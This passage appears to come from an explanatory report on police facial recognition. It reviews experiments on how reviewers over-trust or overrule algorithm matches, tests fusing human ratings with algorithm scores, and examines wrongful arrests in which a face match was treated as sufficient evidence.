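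According to the published averages, participants corrected 1.1 of the system's two errors but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers, so they finished with 36.5 pairs right, fewer than the system's 38. Roughly three-quarters of the mistakes people made with the system's help came from overruling it when it was right. Participants also showed automation bias. They judged the error-prone pairs correctly 78% of the time without a label and 55% of the time with a wrong label.

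The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system gained a median of 10 points from it, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. But those who trusted it corrected fewer of its two errors, an average of 1.06 compared with 1.33. An employer who chose reviewers by their overall score with the system would therefore tend to select trusting people, even though they are worse at correcting its errors, which is the reason for having a reviewer.

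In other experiments too, people scored higher with the algorithm's help than on their own, but lower than the algorithm alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022) found this repeatedly in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (AFRS stands for automated facial recognition systems). They also made their system err only on pairs that over 89% of people judge correctly without help. Participants often left even those errors uncorrected, so difficulty with the faces cannot fully explain why people miss the system's mistakes.

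| Experiment | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, 101 participants | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues, 160 participants | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues, two seconds' viewing | 62.8% | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| Hua and colleagues, five seconds' viewing | 65.5% | 79.3% | 92.3% |
| Hua and colleagues, ten seconds' viewing | 67.6% | 79.8% | 92.3% |

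The unaided figures in the last three rows are derived from the averages that Hua and colleagues published. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm made no mistakes, and participants knew that it had scored over 99.9% on similar tests. Even so, none of the 110 participants did as well as the algorithm.

A reviewer who always agreed with the system would miss errors that they could have caught, as a rough calculation shows. Take a reviewer who, working alone, gets 84% of both same-person and different-person pairs right (a *d′* of 2), and a system that is right 95% of the time. Suppose that the two kinds of pair are equally common and that the reviewer and the system make errors independently. When the system reports "same", the odds are 19 to 1 that it is correct, so the reviewer should overrule it only if the evidence from the faces favours "different" by more than 19 to 1.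 Under the standard signal detection model, a reviewer who follows this rule overturns fewer than 1% of the system's correct answers, catches about 32% of its wrong ones and is right 96% of the time.

The reviewer with the best possible overall score would therefore let two-thirds of the machine's errors through. Someone who ignored the machine would catch 84% of its errors but be right only 84% of the time overall. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Accusing the wrong person is generally worse than losing a lead, so police reviewers should overrule "same" more readily than they would to get the best overall score. The experiments mostly report overall accuracy, which counts the two mistakes equally. Their finding that reviewers score below the algorithm alone is real, but it doesn't fully measure how well review prevents false accusations, which is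 its purpose.

### The minority who beat the machine

Some people do better with the algorithm than either would alone. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, 37 of the 160 participants scored above 95% with the system's help, and 15 of them got every pair right. Another 37 scored exactly 95%. Without help, these 74 people had scored 85.7%, against 79.2% for the rest. People who scored higher with the system also tended to trust it more. This makes sense, because a reviewer needs enough trust to accept the system's many right answers and enough skill to notice its few wrong ones.

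It is less clear how far this ability is a stable trait. Each pair was worth 2.5 points, so one lucky answer could separate a person who equalled the system from one who beat it. Eight of those who scored exactly 95% had corrected both of the system's errors but also overturned two of its right answers. The three participants with perfect scores without help made one, two and three mistakes with it. Unaided accuracy also barely differed between those who scored 95%, 97.5% and 100% with help.

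An easy test can also inflate the number of people who outperform the system. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 students in Germany pairs of photographs taken minutes apart. With the system's help, between 30 and 40 students beat its accuracy of about 93%, depending on what the researchers had told them about the system. Without help, 30 did. Before recruiting reviewers because they beat the system, an agency would have to test the same people more than once and on pairs that are harder to judge.

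### Scores and candidate lists

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), from Towson University in Maryland, is the experiment closest to a police search, which usually returns several candidates. It used surveillance images from real criminal investigations. The 149 online participants, acting as examiners, compared a probe image with three similar-looking men whom a facial recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was the offender. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

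Participants rated each candidate's likeness to the probe from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.21 for the man with a score of 98, 3.58 for the man with 90 and 3.20 for the man with 84. Nearly three-quarters of the participants named one of these innocent men as the offender. In a second task, the candidates came with random biographical details instead of scores. Participants most often named a man described as having committed similar crimes, so that detail affected their final choice as well as the perceived likeness.

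The experiment has two weaknesses. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first and the one with 84 always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the position. Real lists have the same arrangement, so the combined effect is realistic, but a designer cannot tell from it which of the two to change. The second weakness is that 128 of the 149 participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the analysis, and inattentive people may rely on scores more than a working examiner would.

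The order of search results alone can mislead professional fingerprint examiners. In 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of real fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners, who assumed the software had set the order. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

Scores are not always harmful, though. Half of Mueller and colleagues' participants saw a similarity score instead of a label. They improved as much as those who saw a label but leaned less towards answering "same". They moved further towards the algorithm's answer when the score was far from the threshold and stayed nearer their own opinion when it was close. The label didn't show which pairs were borderline, so the other group became too confident about those pairs. But the algorithm made no errors in this experiment, so the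 results can't show whether scores help people catch them.

Another experiment by Kokje and colleagues did include wrong advice. In it, 75 people saw either a label alone or a label with a similarity score, shown as a percentage. The score raised overall accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and all of the benefit came from pairs where the advice was right. Where the advice was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the score, although that difference could be due to chance. The score also made participants more certain of their answers. Apparently, people weigh the evidence when they see only a score, but adding a score to a label mainly makes the label more convincing.

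### Which countermeasures work

Warning people that the algorithm can be wrong is the simplest countermeasure and among the weakest. In the first Kent experiment, the labels influenced students even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. In the second, the labels influenced students who knew that some were wrong. Kokje and colleagues told their 94 students that the system was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy, though it was the same system each time. The students' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The study included only 14 pairs with wrong advice, so it could have missed a small benefit, but on this evidence, telling staff in a training slide that the system can be wrong should not count as a safeguard.

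Some forensic examiners recommend that agencies hide the scores and shuffle the candidate list. The Towson and fingerprint experiments show that both scores and positions affect people, but not that hiding scores or shuffling lists solves the problem. Dror's lists were shuffled, and the examiners still favoured the top print because they believed that the software had put it there. Shuffling would help only if reviewers knew about it, and none of these experiments tested that. Shuffling could also cause an operator to miss the right person. If he is in the gallery and the probe is good, he is usually near the top of the sorted list, but an operator with 200 unsorted candidates may tire before reaching him. Hiding the scores avoids this problem because the operator can still work down the list in order, but its effect on police operators is also untested.

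Another common proposal is to record the reviewer's own judgment before revealing the machine's answer. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment did this for every pair of faces, but wrong advice still led them to change many correct answers to wrong ones. On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% of its starting value. Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, which probably made them more willing to accept it. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so it cannot show whether answering first helped.

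In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They followed the advice less than people who saw it together with the faces, and they rejected wrong advice with more confidence. But they also rejected right advice more often, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. This method might still be an improvement for police searches, though not for border queues, because it reduces false accusations but loses more leads. A written first opinion would also let a supervisor check later whether the reviewer had recognised the face or merely agreed with the software.

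The same researchers tested advice that people could request, from a system that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Again, overall accuracy did not change significantly. People who asked for a label followed it more than people who received one automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. Those who asked for similarity ratings followed the advice less. Police software could offer advice on request for a single pair, but not for a candidate list, because the list is itself the advice and the operator has nothing to look at without it.

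More time helps a little. Before seeing the system's answer, participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment judged 62.8% of the pairs correctly after two seconds and 67.6% after ten. With the system's help, the gap shrank to about two points. Wrong advice seemed to do less harm after ten seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each person saw only two pairs with wrong advice at each speed. In an earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, time pressure had no significant effect on reliance. Ten seconds is also far shorter than the half day a full Danish comparison takes. These results don't show whether several minutes of feature-by-feature study would protect a reviewer from a wrong answer, which matters more for retrospective searches.

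Agencies could also add known false matches to reviewers' normal work, so that reviewers keep expecting errors. The evidence for doing this is indirect. People miss more different-person pairs when these are rare, and the students in the third Kent experiment did badly after a long stretch without wrong labels. However, Kokje and colleagues varied the share of different-person pairs from 50% down to 5% and found no reliable change in accuracy, although people leaned more towards "same" when such pairs were rare. The blocks with low shares contained only four and two different-person pairs, too few to draw a firm conclusion. An agency could at least use planted cases to measure how often its own reviewers catch an error, which it cannot do with ordinary searches because nobody knows the right answer.

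### Would trained police staff do better?

The participants in these face-matching experiments were students or members of the public, not police officers. Their mistakes harmed no one, and most earned a few pounds or dollars for half an hour's work. In one of the published peer reviews of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, the reviewer objects that forensic examiners are more cautious than untrained people and make fewer confident errors, so scores may sway them less.

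That objection is fair for examiners but weaker for the search operator with a course certificate or the officer with a phone app, since passport officers did no better than students when they compared faces without a displayed answer. Experts can be swayed too. Fingerprint examiners favoured the top of the list, and in a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The little evidence on professional face matchers suggests that wrong advice lowers their accuracy too.

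Experience with a system may make its users easier to sway. After 40 pairs, 14 of Carragher and colleagues' 30 sceptics said the system had helped them, and an operator who has used the same software for years has had far longer to come to trust it. Higher stakes might have the opposite effect, but a modest incentive did not solve the problem. Kokje and colleagues promised a bonus to the best tenth of participants in their experiments on the timing of advice, and overall accuracy still did not differ significantly between the ways of presenting the advice.

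These experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effect in police work than to its size. In most of them the system was right more than nine times out of ten, so agreeing with it was usually sensible, but in a search without a threshold nearly every candidate is wrong. The simulated errors were also somewhat artificial. Carragher, Hua and their colleagues used an algorithm that made few or no mistakes on their photographs, and they added errors by reversing its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold. A police reviewer sees the highest-scoring stranger out of millions, usually beside a poor probe image. The stranger's resemblance to the person sought and the poor image both make the reviewer less sure, and in Hua and colleagues' experiment unsure people were the most likely to adopt the algorithm's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

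## When a person and an algorithm together identify faces better than either alone

A person and an algorithm can identify faces more accurately together than either does alone, but so far mainly when they score the faces independently. In this method, which researchers call fusion, the person rates how alike two faces are, the algorithm produces its own score, and a formula averages the two numbers. In most of the experiments where people saw the algorithm's answer, they ended up less accurate than the algorithm.

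Police review is sequential, with a person accepting or rejecting a match the software has already reported. The reviewer has to weigh their own opinion against the software's, and people do this badly. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Carragher and Hancock's 2022 experiments and compared the participants with statistical models of two judges combining their information. The models ranged from efficient ones to ones in which most of the information is wasted, and the participants' performance was closest to the least efficient. Fusion uses a formula to combine the two opinions, so they are weighed the same way every time.

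### Why averaging removes errors

Suppose a person and an algorithm each rate four pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person).

| Pair | Truth | Person | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B | Same | −2 | +3 | +0.5 |
| C | Different | −3 | +2 | −0.5 |
| D | Different | −1 | −3 | −2 |

The person is wrong about B and the algorithm is wrong about C, but the average is right about all four. Averaging works here because the two make mistakes on different pairs, and whichever is right gives the stronger rating. If the algorithm had also given B a −2, the average would have been wrong. If the person had been less sure about C and rated it −1, the average would have been +0.5, which is also wrong.

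Most fusion studies measure accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of same-person pairs that a judge accepts against the share of different-person pairs accepted, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the chance that the judge scores a random same-person pair above a random different-person pair, which is the measure used in the 2018 test of examiners and students. The example has four such comparisons (A with C, A with D, B with C and B with D). The person and the algorithm each get three right, for an AUC of 0.75, and averaging their scores puts all four in the right order.

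### Whose errors differ

Averaging the ratings of several people also improves accuracy. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had 113 Americans judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. Individuals judged 81.8% of the pairs correctly the first time. Averaging two people's ratings raised this to 84.9%, and averaging three people's raised it to 88.5%. Averaging one person's three ratings gave only 84.0%. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.54 and one person's repeated ratings at about 0.7, so a second person's rating added more new information than a repeat rating from the same person.

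Most of the gain came from same-person pairs. Groups of three recognised 95.2% of these, compared with 85.0% for individuals, but they rejected only 81.7% of the different-person pairs, against 78.7% for individuals. Participants became more likely to answer "same" as the session went on, and averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. When another 83 people did the three rounds a week apart, the bias grew less, and groups of three rejected 84.8% of the different-person pairs, up from 77.3%. A police unit that averaged the ratings of tired reviewers might therefore find more offenders without protecting innocent people much better.

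Pairing a person with an algorithm can identify faces more accurately than pairing two people. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, averaged the ratings from their test of examiners, reviewers, super-recognisers and students. Combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm, whose own AUC was 0.96, raised the examiners' median AUC from 0.93 to 1, significantly better than combining two examiners' ratings. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners or three super-recognisers to reach the same median. Ten students together reached a median of 0.88, lower than that of a single examiner.

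An algorithm could help an examiner even if it was much less accurate, though its skill still mattered. One with an AUC of 0.68 added nothing, while one with an AUC of 0.76, far below the typical examiner's, helped as much as a second examiner did. The best algorithm also reduced confident mistakes more than a second person did. Phillips and colleagues concluded that people and algorithms have different strengths and weaknesses.

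Towler, Dunn and colleagues found more direct evidence of this in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023). They gave examiners, super-recognisers, novices and ten neural networks 20 face comparisons from an international proficiency test for forensic laboratories. On same-person pairs, the ratings of people and networks correlated weakly, at 0.27. On different-person pairs the correlation was −0.19, so strangers who looked more alike to people tended to get lower scores from the networks. Only seven pairs showed different people, so the correlation may not be negative in other tests.

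Combinations of people and networks had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99, almost always higher than combinations of only people or only networks. Combining two networks improved accuracy little, probably because developers build and train them in similar ways. The highest figures are somewhat inflated because Towler and colleagues picked the best network and its best partners by their scores on this same test. They report much the same pattern for almost all the networks, though, and call for tests of such teams on new faces.

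In their results, nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident "same person" answers, whereas the examiners made no errors of that kind. This matters when choosing whose ratings to average, because a confident error shifts the average more than a hesitant one.

### The proximal accuracy rule

In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) used existing results from 73 people to study how accurate a person must be for it to be worth averaging their ratings with an algorithm's. They were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 people who had attended a meeting of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group but had no training in identifying faces. Each person had seen 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds a pair and rated them from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people). Half the pairs showed the same person,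 so an AUC summarises 42 × 42 = 1,764 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair.

The algorithm's output was a distance between two templates, which is larger for less similar faces but has a scale of its own. The researchers converted each distance *s* to the human scale:

scaled score = (*s* − *s*min) / (*s*max − *s*min) × (*h*max − *h*min) + *h*min

Here *s*min and *s*max are the algorithm's smallest and largest distances on the test, and *h*min and *h*max are the lowest and highest human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the smallest distance becomes 1, the largest becomes 5, and a distance halfway between them becomes 3. If the person rated the pair with that halfway distance a 2, the fused score would be 2.5.

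Phillips and colleagues measured the benefit of each partnership by subtracting the better partner's AUC from the AUC of the pair's average. The benefit shrank as the gap between the partners' accuracies grew, with a correlation of −0.90 for people paired with the algorithm and −0.74 for the 2,628 possible pairs of people. They call the resulting principle, that two judges should be combined only if their accuracies are close, the proximal accuracy rule.

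The algorithm had an AUC of 0.947, and the best cut-off for the gap between its AUC and a person's was 0.092, so people with an AUC as low as 0.855 could be useful. For a reviewer with an AUC of 0.90, the gap is 0.047, so the unit should average the reviewer's ratings with the algorithm's scores. For a reviewer with an AUC of 0.80, the gap is 0.147, so the unit should use the algorithm's score alone.

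A rough calculation shows why the second reviewer does harm. Under the standard signal detection model, if two judges' scores have the same spread and count equally, their average has

AUC = Φ( (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / √(2(1 + *r*)) )

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the judges' own AUCs converted to points on the normal curve, Φ converts back, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors (*r* = 0), the reviewer with 0.90 would raise the result to 0.98 and the reviewer with 0.80 would raise it to 0.96, so both would help. A correlation of about 0.37 reproduces the cut-off that the researchers found. The first reviewer then still helps, giving 0.96, but the second lowers the result to 0.93.

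Even in that case, the weaker reviewer's rating contains information that the algorithm's score lacks. Averaging does harm because it gives that rating half the weight. A formula that gave it less weight could in principle still improve accuracy, but Phillips and colleagues tested only equal weights. Their rule therefore applies to simple averaging and may be too strict for better formulas.

### How far to trust the cut-off

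The researchers compared several ways of organising a whole group of reviewers, and repeated the analysis on a second test with 184 people, 20 pairs and a different algorithm. "Selective fusion" in the table means averaging only the people within the cut-off and replacing the others with the algorithm alone.

| Mean AUC | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
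| Everyone averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People in random pairs | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| People in the best possible pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |

On the first test, averaging each person's judgments with the algorithm's did better on average than the algorithm alone, but 18 of the 73 partnerships did worse than the algorithm, and the worst scored 0.874. No partnership scored below 0.947 with selective fusion. On the second test, averaging everyone with the algorithm did worse than using the algorithm alone, so choosing the partners mattered more.

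However, part of selective fusion's advantage comes from how it was tested. Phillips and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and chose the one with the highest mean AUC on the same people and faces they used to report the result. A cut-off near zero amounts to using the algorithm alone, and a very large one amounts to averaging everyone, so the best cut-off could hardly have done worse than either on those data. The researchers also measured each person's accuracy on the same face pairs whose judgments they were fusing, which a police unit could not do with real cases. They fitted only one number, so the gain would probably shrink on new faces but not disappear.

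The second test doesn't settle this, because the researchers fitted a new cut-off to it. The new cut-off was 0.188, about twice as large as the first, so a reviewer with an AUC of 0.80 would now be worth including. The benefit again shrank as the gap grew, with a correlation of −0.85. But the data came from the 2018 study, which had already shown that fusion worked on these faces. The test is also small. Comparing each of its 12 same-person pairs with each of its 8 different-person pairs gives only 96 comparisons. The algorithm got 92 of them right, and the median under selective fusion corresponds to 93.

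The results for human pairs need similar caution. On the first test, the best possible pairs did about as well as selective fusion, and the small difference could be due to chance. But the researchers needed the right answers to find those pairs, because they searched for the set of partnerships with the highest fused accuracy. Random pairs did no better than the algorithm on the first test and much worse on the second. A unit that asks whoever is free for a second opinion is closer to using random pairs, and this also takes two people's time for every face.

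All these tests used fairly good photographs, and none had more than 42 different-person pairs. They can show that fusion ranks faces better overall, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it would accept a stranger at the very strict thresholds a large gallery requires.

### Fewer useful partners as algorithms improve

The algorithm in the first test dates from 2015 and the one in the second from 2017. Carragher and Hancock reported in 2022 that a newer network from the University of Surrey had correctly classified all 168 pairs in the full version of the first test. Pairing that network with a person could not improve its score on that test, and could lower it if the person performed poorly.

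The averaging formula gives a rough idea of how the number of people who can help shrinks. The table shows the lowest AUC at which a person would still help, first if the errors are independent and then if their correlation is 0.37, as the first test implies.

| Algorithm's AUC | Person needed, independent errors | Person needed, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.947 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
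| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If their errors were correlated, even an examiner with an AUC of 0.93 would fall just short of the accuracy needed to improve on an algorithm with an AUC of 0.99. These figures hold only when the person and the algorithm take the same test, because AUC depends heavily on the faces used. The 2015 network that scored 0.947 on the first test had scored only 0.68 on the 20 pairs in the 2018 study.

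People may still be able to help with the hardest faces, since Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers rejected most of the closest lookalikes. But this doesn't show that averaging would help. Each algorithm had scored every true match in that experiment above every stranger, so a higher threshold would have removed all the strangers without human help. A fair test of fusion today would need faces that current algorithms rank wrongly, preferably from the kind of footage police search with.

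### What a police unit would have to change

In 2025, Merino and colleagues found no evidence that anyone was using fusion in operational work. Before adopting it, a unit would have to test its reviewers and its algorithm on the same pairs, with known answers and images like those in its own cases. The test would need many pairs. By the usual formula, an AUC of 0.855 on 84 pairs has a margin of error of about ±0.08, nearly as large as the cut-off of 0.092. A test of 20 pairs would give little indication of whether a reviewer is above or below the cut-off.

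The unit would also have to hide the algorithm's score and the candidate's rank until the reviewer had rated the pair. In fusion, the reviewer can't change that first rating, but the people who answered first in Kokje and colleagues' experiment could still change theirs.

Hiding the score does not make the two judgments fully independent, because the reviewer knows that the software picked every face on the candidate list. The fusion experiments avoided this problem by using separate pairs, half or more of which showed the same person. A colleague could mix the real candidate pair with pairs whose answers are known, so that the reviewer could not assume the software favoured any particular pair. None of these studies tested this method, or fusion on a candidate list.

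The unit would need to settle on the formula before anyone saw the scores, or an investigator could choose whichever version produced a lead. Rescaling requires a smallest and largest distance, which a single case can't provide, so the unit would have to take them from a reference set of similar images. The unit would also have to set the weights and the fused score that counts as a possible match.

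A police unit that averages a reviewer's rating with the algorithm's would also have to decide what to do with weak reviewers. The proximal accuracy rule replaces them with the algorithm, but police rules require a human check, so the pair of images would have to go to a stronger reviewer instead. Averaging can also cancel out the rating of someone who has seen a decisive difference. Edakoth and colleagues point out that people can use scars, marks and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. If a reviewer rates a pair −3 because of a missing scar and the algorithm rates it +3, the average is 0. A unit more worried about false accusations than lost leads could let any confident "different" rating from a reviewer block the match.

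Towler and colleagues suggest having super-recognisers screen the candidate list, forensic examiners or a laboratory team independently examine the likely matches, and a second network check the result. They present this as a design to test on new faces. Even if it worked, the result would be only a lead.

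## Gathering independent evidence before an arrest

Once a possible match gives the investigating officer a name, the officer has to find out whether anything besides the face connects that person to the offence. A practical test is to set aside the match, along with every opinion formed by looking at the matched photograph, and ask what still links the person to the crime. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, describes nearly the same test in The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story, arguing that police should not arrest anyone without "some independent basis, not tied to the facial recognition".

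Detectives had little evidence against Kimberlee Williams apart from her face. In December 2019, a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a bank in Montgomery County, Maryland. The bank's investigator posted stills of her on CrimeDex, a network where police and company investigators share bulletins. Somebody replied that facial recognition software had returned Williams as a possible match. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Detectives compared the stills with photographs from her past arrests and decided that she was the woman. Their only other evidence was her record of writing bad cheques in Oklahoma. Three Maryland counties charged her, and she spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors dropped the last of the charges.

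A record for similar crimes is weak support for a match. Many police galleries consist of arrest photographs, so most of the unrelated people a search returns will have been arrested for something, and some for a similar crime. Knowing about the record can also sway the reviewer's judgment of the face, as the Towson experiment showed.

### Checks that could have cleared the suspect

Footage and witnesses often reveal an offender's height, build or tattoos, which a face search does not use. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019 for breaking a teacher's phone, had tattoos on his arms and above his left eyebrow, while the offender had none. According to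 Inquest's *Tech Won’t Fix Eyewitness Identification*, prosecutors insisted that Oliver could have got them in the two months between the incident and his arrest.

The arresting officers have a last chance to notice such differences when they meet the suspect. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking and held her for 11 hours, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman they were looking for was not. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, describes a case in England. Choudhury had spent almost 10 hours in custody when officers came to interview him about a burglary, and they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the CCTV still. This is one side's version, as Choudhury is pursuing a claim against the police. If it is right, a careful look at him on the doorstep would have shown the arresting officers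 that they had the wrong man.

Choudhury lived in Southampton, more than 100 miles from the burglary in Milton Keynes. Such a distance should make an investigator more doubtful than it seems to have done in these cases, although it does not clear anyone. Suppose that one in ten burglars lives more than 100 miles from the burglary, while nine in ten people in a national gallery do. Learning that a candidate lives that far away would then divide the odds that he is the burglar by nine, so a 50% chance would fall to 10%.

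An investigator can then look for evidence of where the person was. Timesheets cleared Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom police in Jacksonville, Florida, accused of selling a stolen car. Bank records cleared Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman accused of bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Kimberlee Williams's Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma on the relevant dates. All this evidence existed before the arrests. Questioning a guilty suspect first can alert them, but police can check public posts without the suspect knowing.

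Lacking an alibi is much weaker evidence of guilt than having one is of innocence. Police near St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault on a train platform. He thinks he was at home with his family on the day of the assault, but police first approached him eight months later, when he could no longer prove it.

The date of the gallery photograph also matters. Choudhury's was more than four years old, and the one that led Detroit police to Robert Williams came from an expired driving licence. An old picture is a reason to find a recent one and compare that as well. The match shouldn't be discarded because of the picture's age, since an old picture can still lead to the right person, as Craig Walters's 14-year-old custody photograph did. Being in a custody gallery is not a sign of guilt, since Choudhury's photograph was in the police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

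Michael King, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology who considers facial recognition an invaluable tool, told the Post that officers must also look for evidence that the match is wrong. Several investigators already had such evidence. The teacher in Oliver's case had named a former student as the culprit, but police dropped that lead after the search. One of the Maryland frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and there is no sign that anyone looked into it. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man.

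### Why a witness who picks the matched photograph adds little

After a match, police often show a witness the candidate's photograph in a line-up with five others. The algorithm chose the candidate because he looks like the offender, so if the match is wrong, the same resemblance can mislead the witness. If the witness picks the candidate, that identification is therefore less independent of the match than it seems.

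The other five photographs, known as fillers, make this worse because police choose people who resemble their suspect. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes a lawsuit in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out that such fillers resemble the candidate, not necessarily the offender. The candidate is therefore likely to look more like the offender than the fillers do, even when he is innocent. A federal court in Michigan accepted this reasoning in Woodruff's lawsuit in 2025.

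Probabilities show how much the witness's choice is worth. It changes the odds that the suspect is the offender as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(witness picks him | he is the offender) / P(witness picks him | he is innocent)

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a witness picks the real offender 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and picks somebody 30% of the time when he is absent. If police found an innocent suspect through, say, a car seen nearby, he looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, so his share of that 30% is about 5%. A pick then multiplies the odds that the suspect is the offender by 60/5, or 12. If a face search found the innocent suspect instead, he is a lookalike, and the witness might pick him 40% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

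The table starts from a 50% or 20% chance that the suspect is the offender. The last row assumes that a phone record would place 80% of offenders at the scene but only 1% of innocent suspects.

| New evidence | Chance of guilt, from 50% | Chance of guilt, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One witness, suspect found by other means | 92% | 75% |
| One witness, suspect found by face search | 60% | 27% |
| Two witnesses, suspect found by other means | 99% | 97% |
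| Two witnesses, suspect found by face search | 69% | 36% |
| Phone record, no witness | 99% | 95% |

The result depends heavily on the 40%. If witnesses picked the innocent lookalike only 20% of the time, one pick would raise a 50% chance to 75%. If they picked him as often as the real offender, a pick would leave the chance at 50%. The problem is probably worse with larger galleries, which tend to contain closer lookalikes.

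An officer who compares the two photographs repeats the algorithm's task even more directly. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 67% of the true matches and 21% of the closest-matching strangers, so a volunteer's judgment that two photographs show the same person would raise the probability of a true match from 50% to 76%, or from 20% to 44%. A detective's judgment is probably weaker evidence, because the image is usually poorer and the detective already knows the software's answer. The operator who ran the search has often made the same comparison already.

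Richardson's case shows how convincing a mistaken identification can become. In April 2025, a man reported that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car in a Jacksonville car park. An officer's facial recognition search with an image of the seller returned Richardson with a score of 85%. The buyer and his brother, who had each spent about half an hour with the seller, picked Richardson from separate line-ups. The sheriff's office defends the investigation in Action News Jax's *JSO*, maintaining that facial recognition was "one tool, but certainly not the only tool". One judge found probable cause and signed the warrant. A second judge also found probable cause after a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again.

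That is true, but all the specific evidence the office cites depends on Richardson's face. The buyer had already chosen Richardson's photograph before identifying him in court, so the second identification was not independent of the first. Prosecutors considered the 85% match and the two witnesses enough for probable cause, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. The sheriff's office called the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", which makes it easy to misread as an 85% chance of guilt. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail in two states and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

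Some witnesses have little or no memory of the offender. Press reports in *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* that the person who picked Robert Williams from a line-up was a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but had never seen the thief in person. The line-up was therefore just another comparison with the same footage. In Gatlin's case, the witness was the injured guard, who told police that a brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first put Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to another man. He changed his choice to Gatlin after a detective urged him to think about the attacker's complexion and to imagine the men in a hat. A judge later ruled the identification inadmissible. By then Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

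Maryland transit police were looking for a man who had punched a bus driver in March 2022, and an analyst's search had suggested Alonzo Sawyer. They showed video of the man to Sawyer's probation officer, who was supposed to know Sawyer but had met him only twice, both times in a face mask. The probation officer had said beforehand that he was not certain, but he signed a statement identifying Sawyer.

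The evidence that emerged after Sawyer's arrest suggested that he was not the attacker. His sister-in-law said he had been asleep on her couch, and officers who searched her home did not find the attacker's clothes. Sawyer was decades older than the attacker appeared to be, and at six feet six he would have had to duck to board the bus, which the attacker did not do. The bus driver looked at his picture and wrote, "Not the person who assaulted me." Sawyer still stayed in jail until after his wife drove to see the probation officer, who then told police he had doubts. The local prosecutor has since said Sawyer was "wronged" and should never have been arrested.

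A line-up is more useful after police have found independent evidence, because a mistaken identification can then do less damage. If police hold the line-up first, a confident witness may persuade them that they can stop looking for other evidence.

### When the probe shows the wrong person

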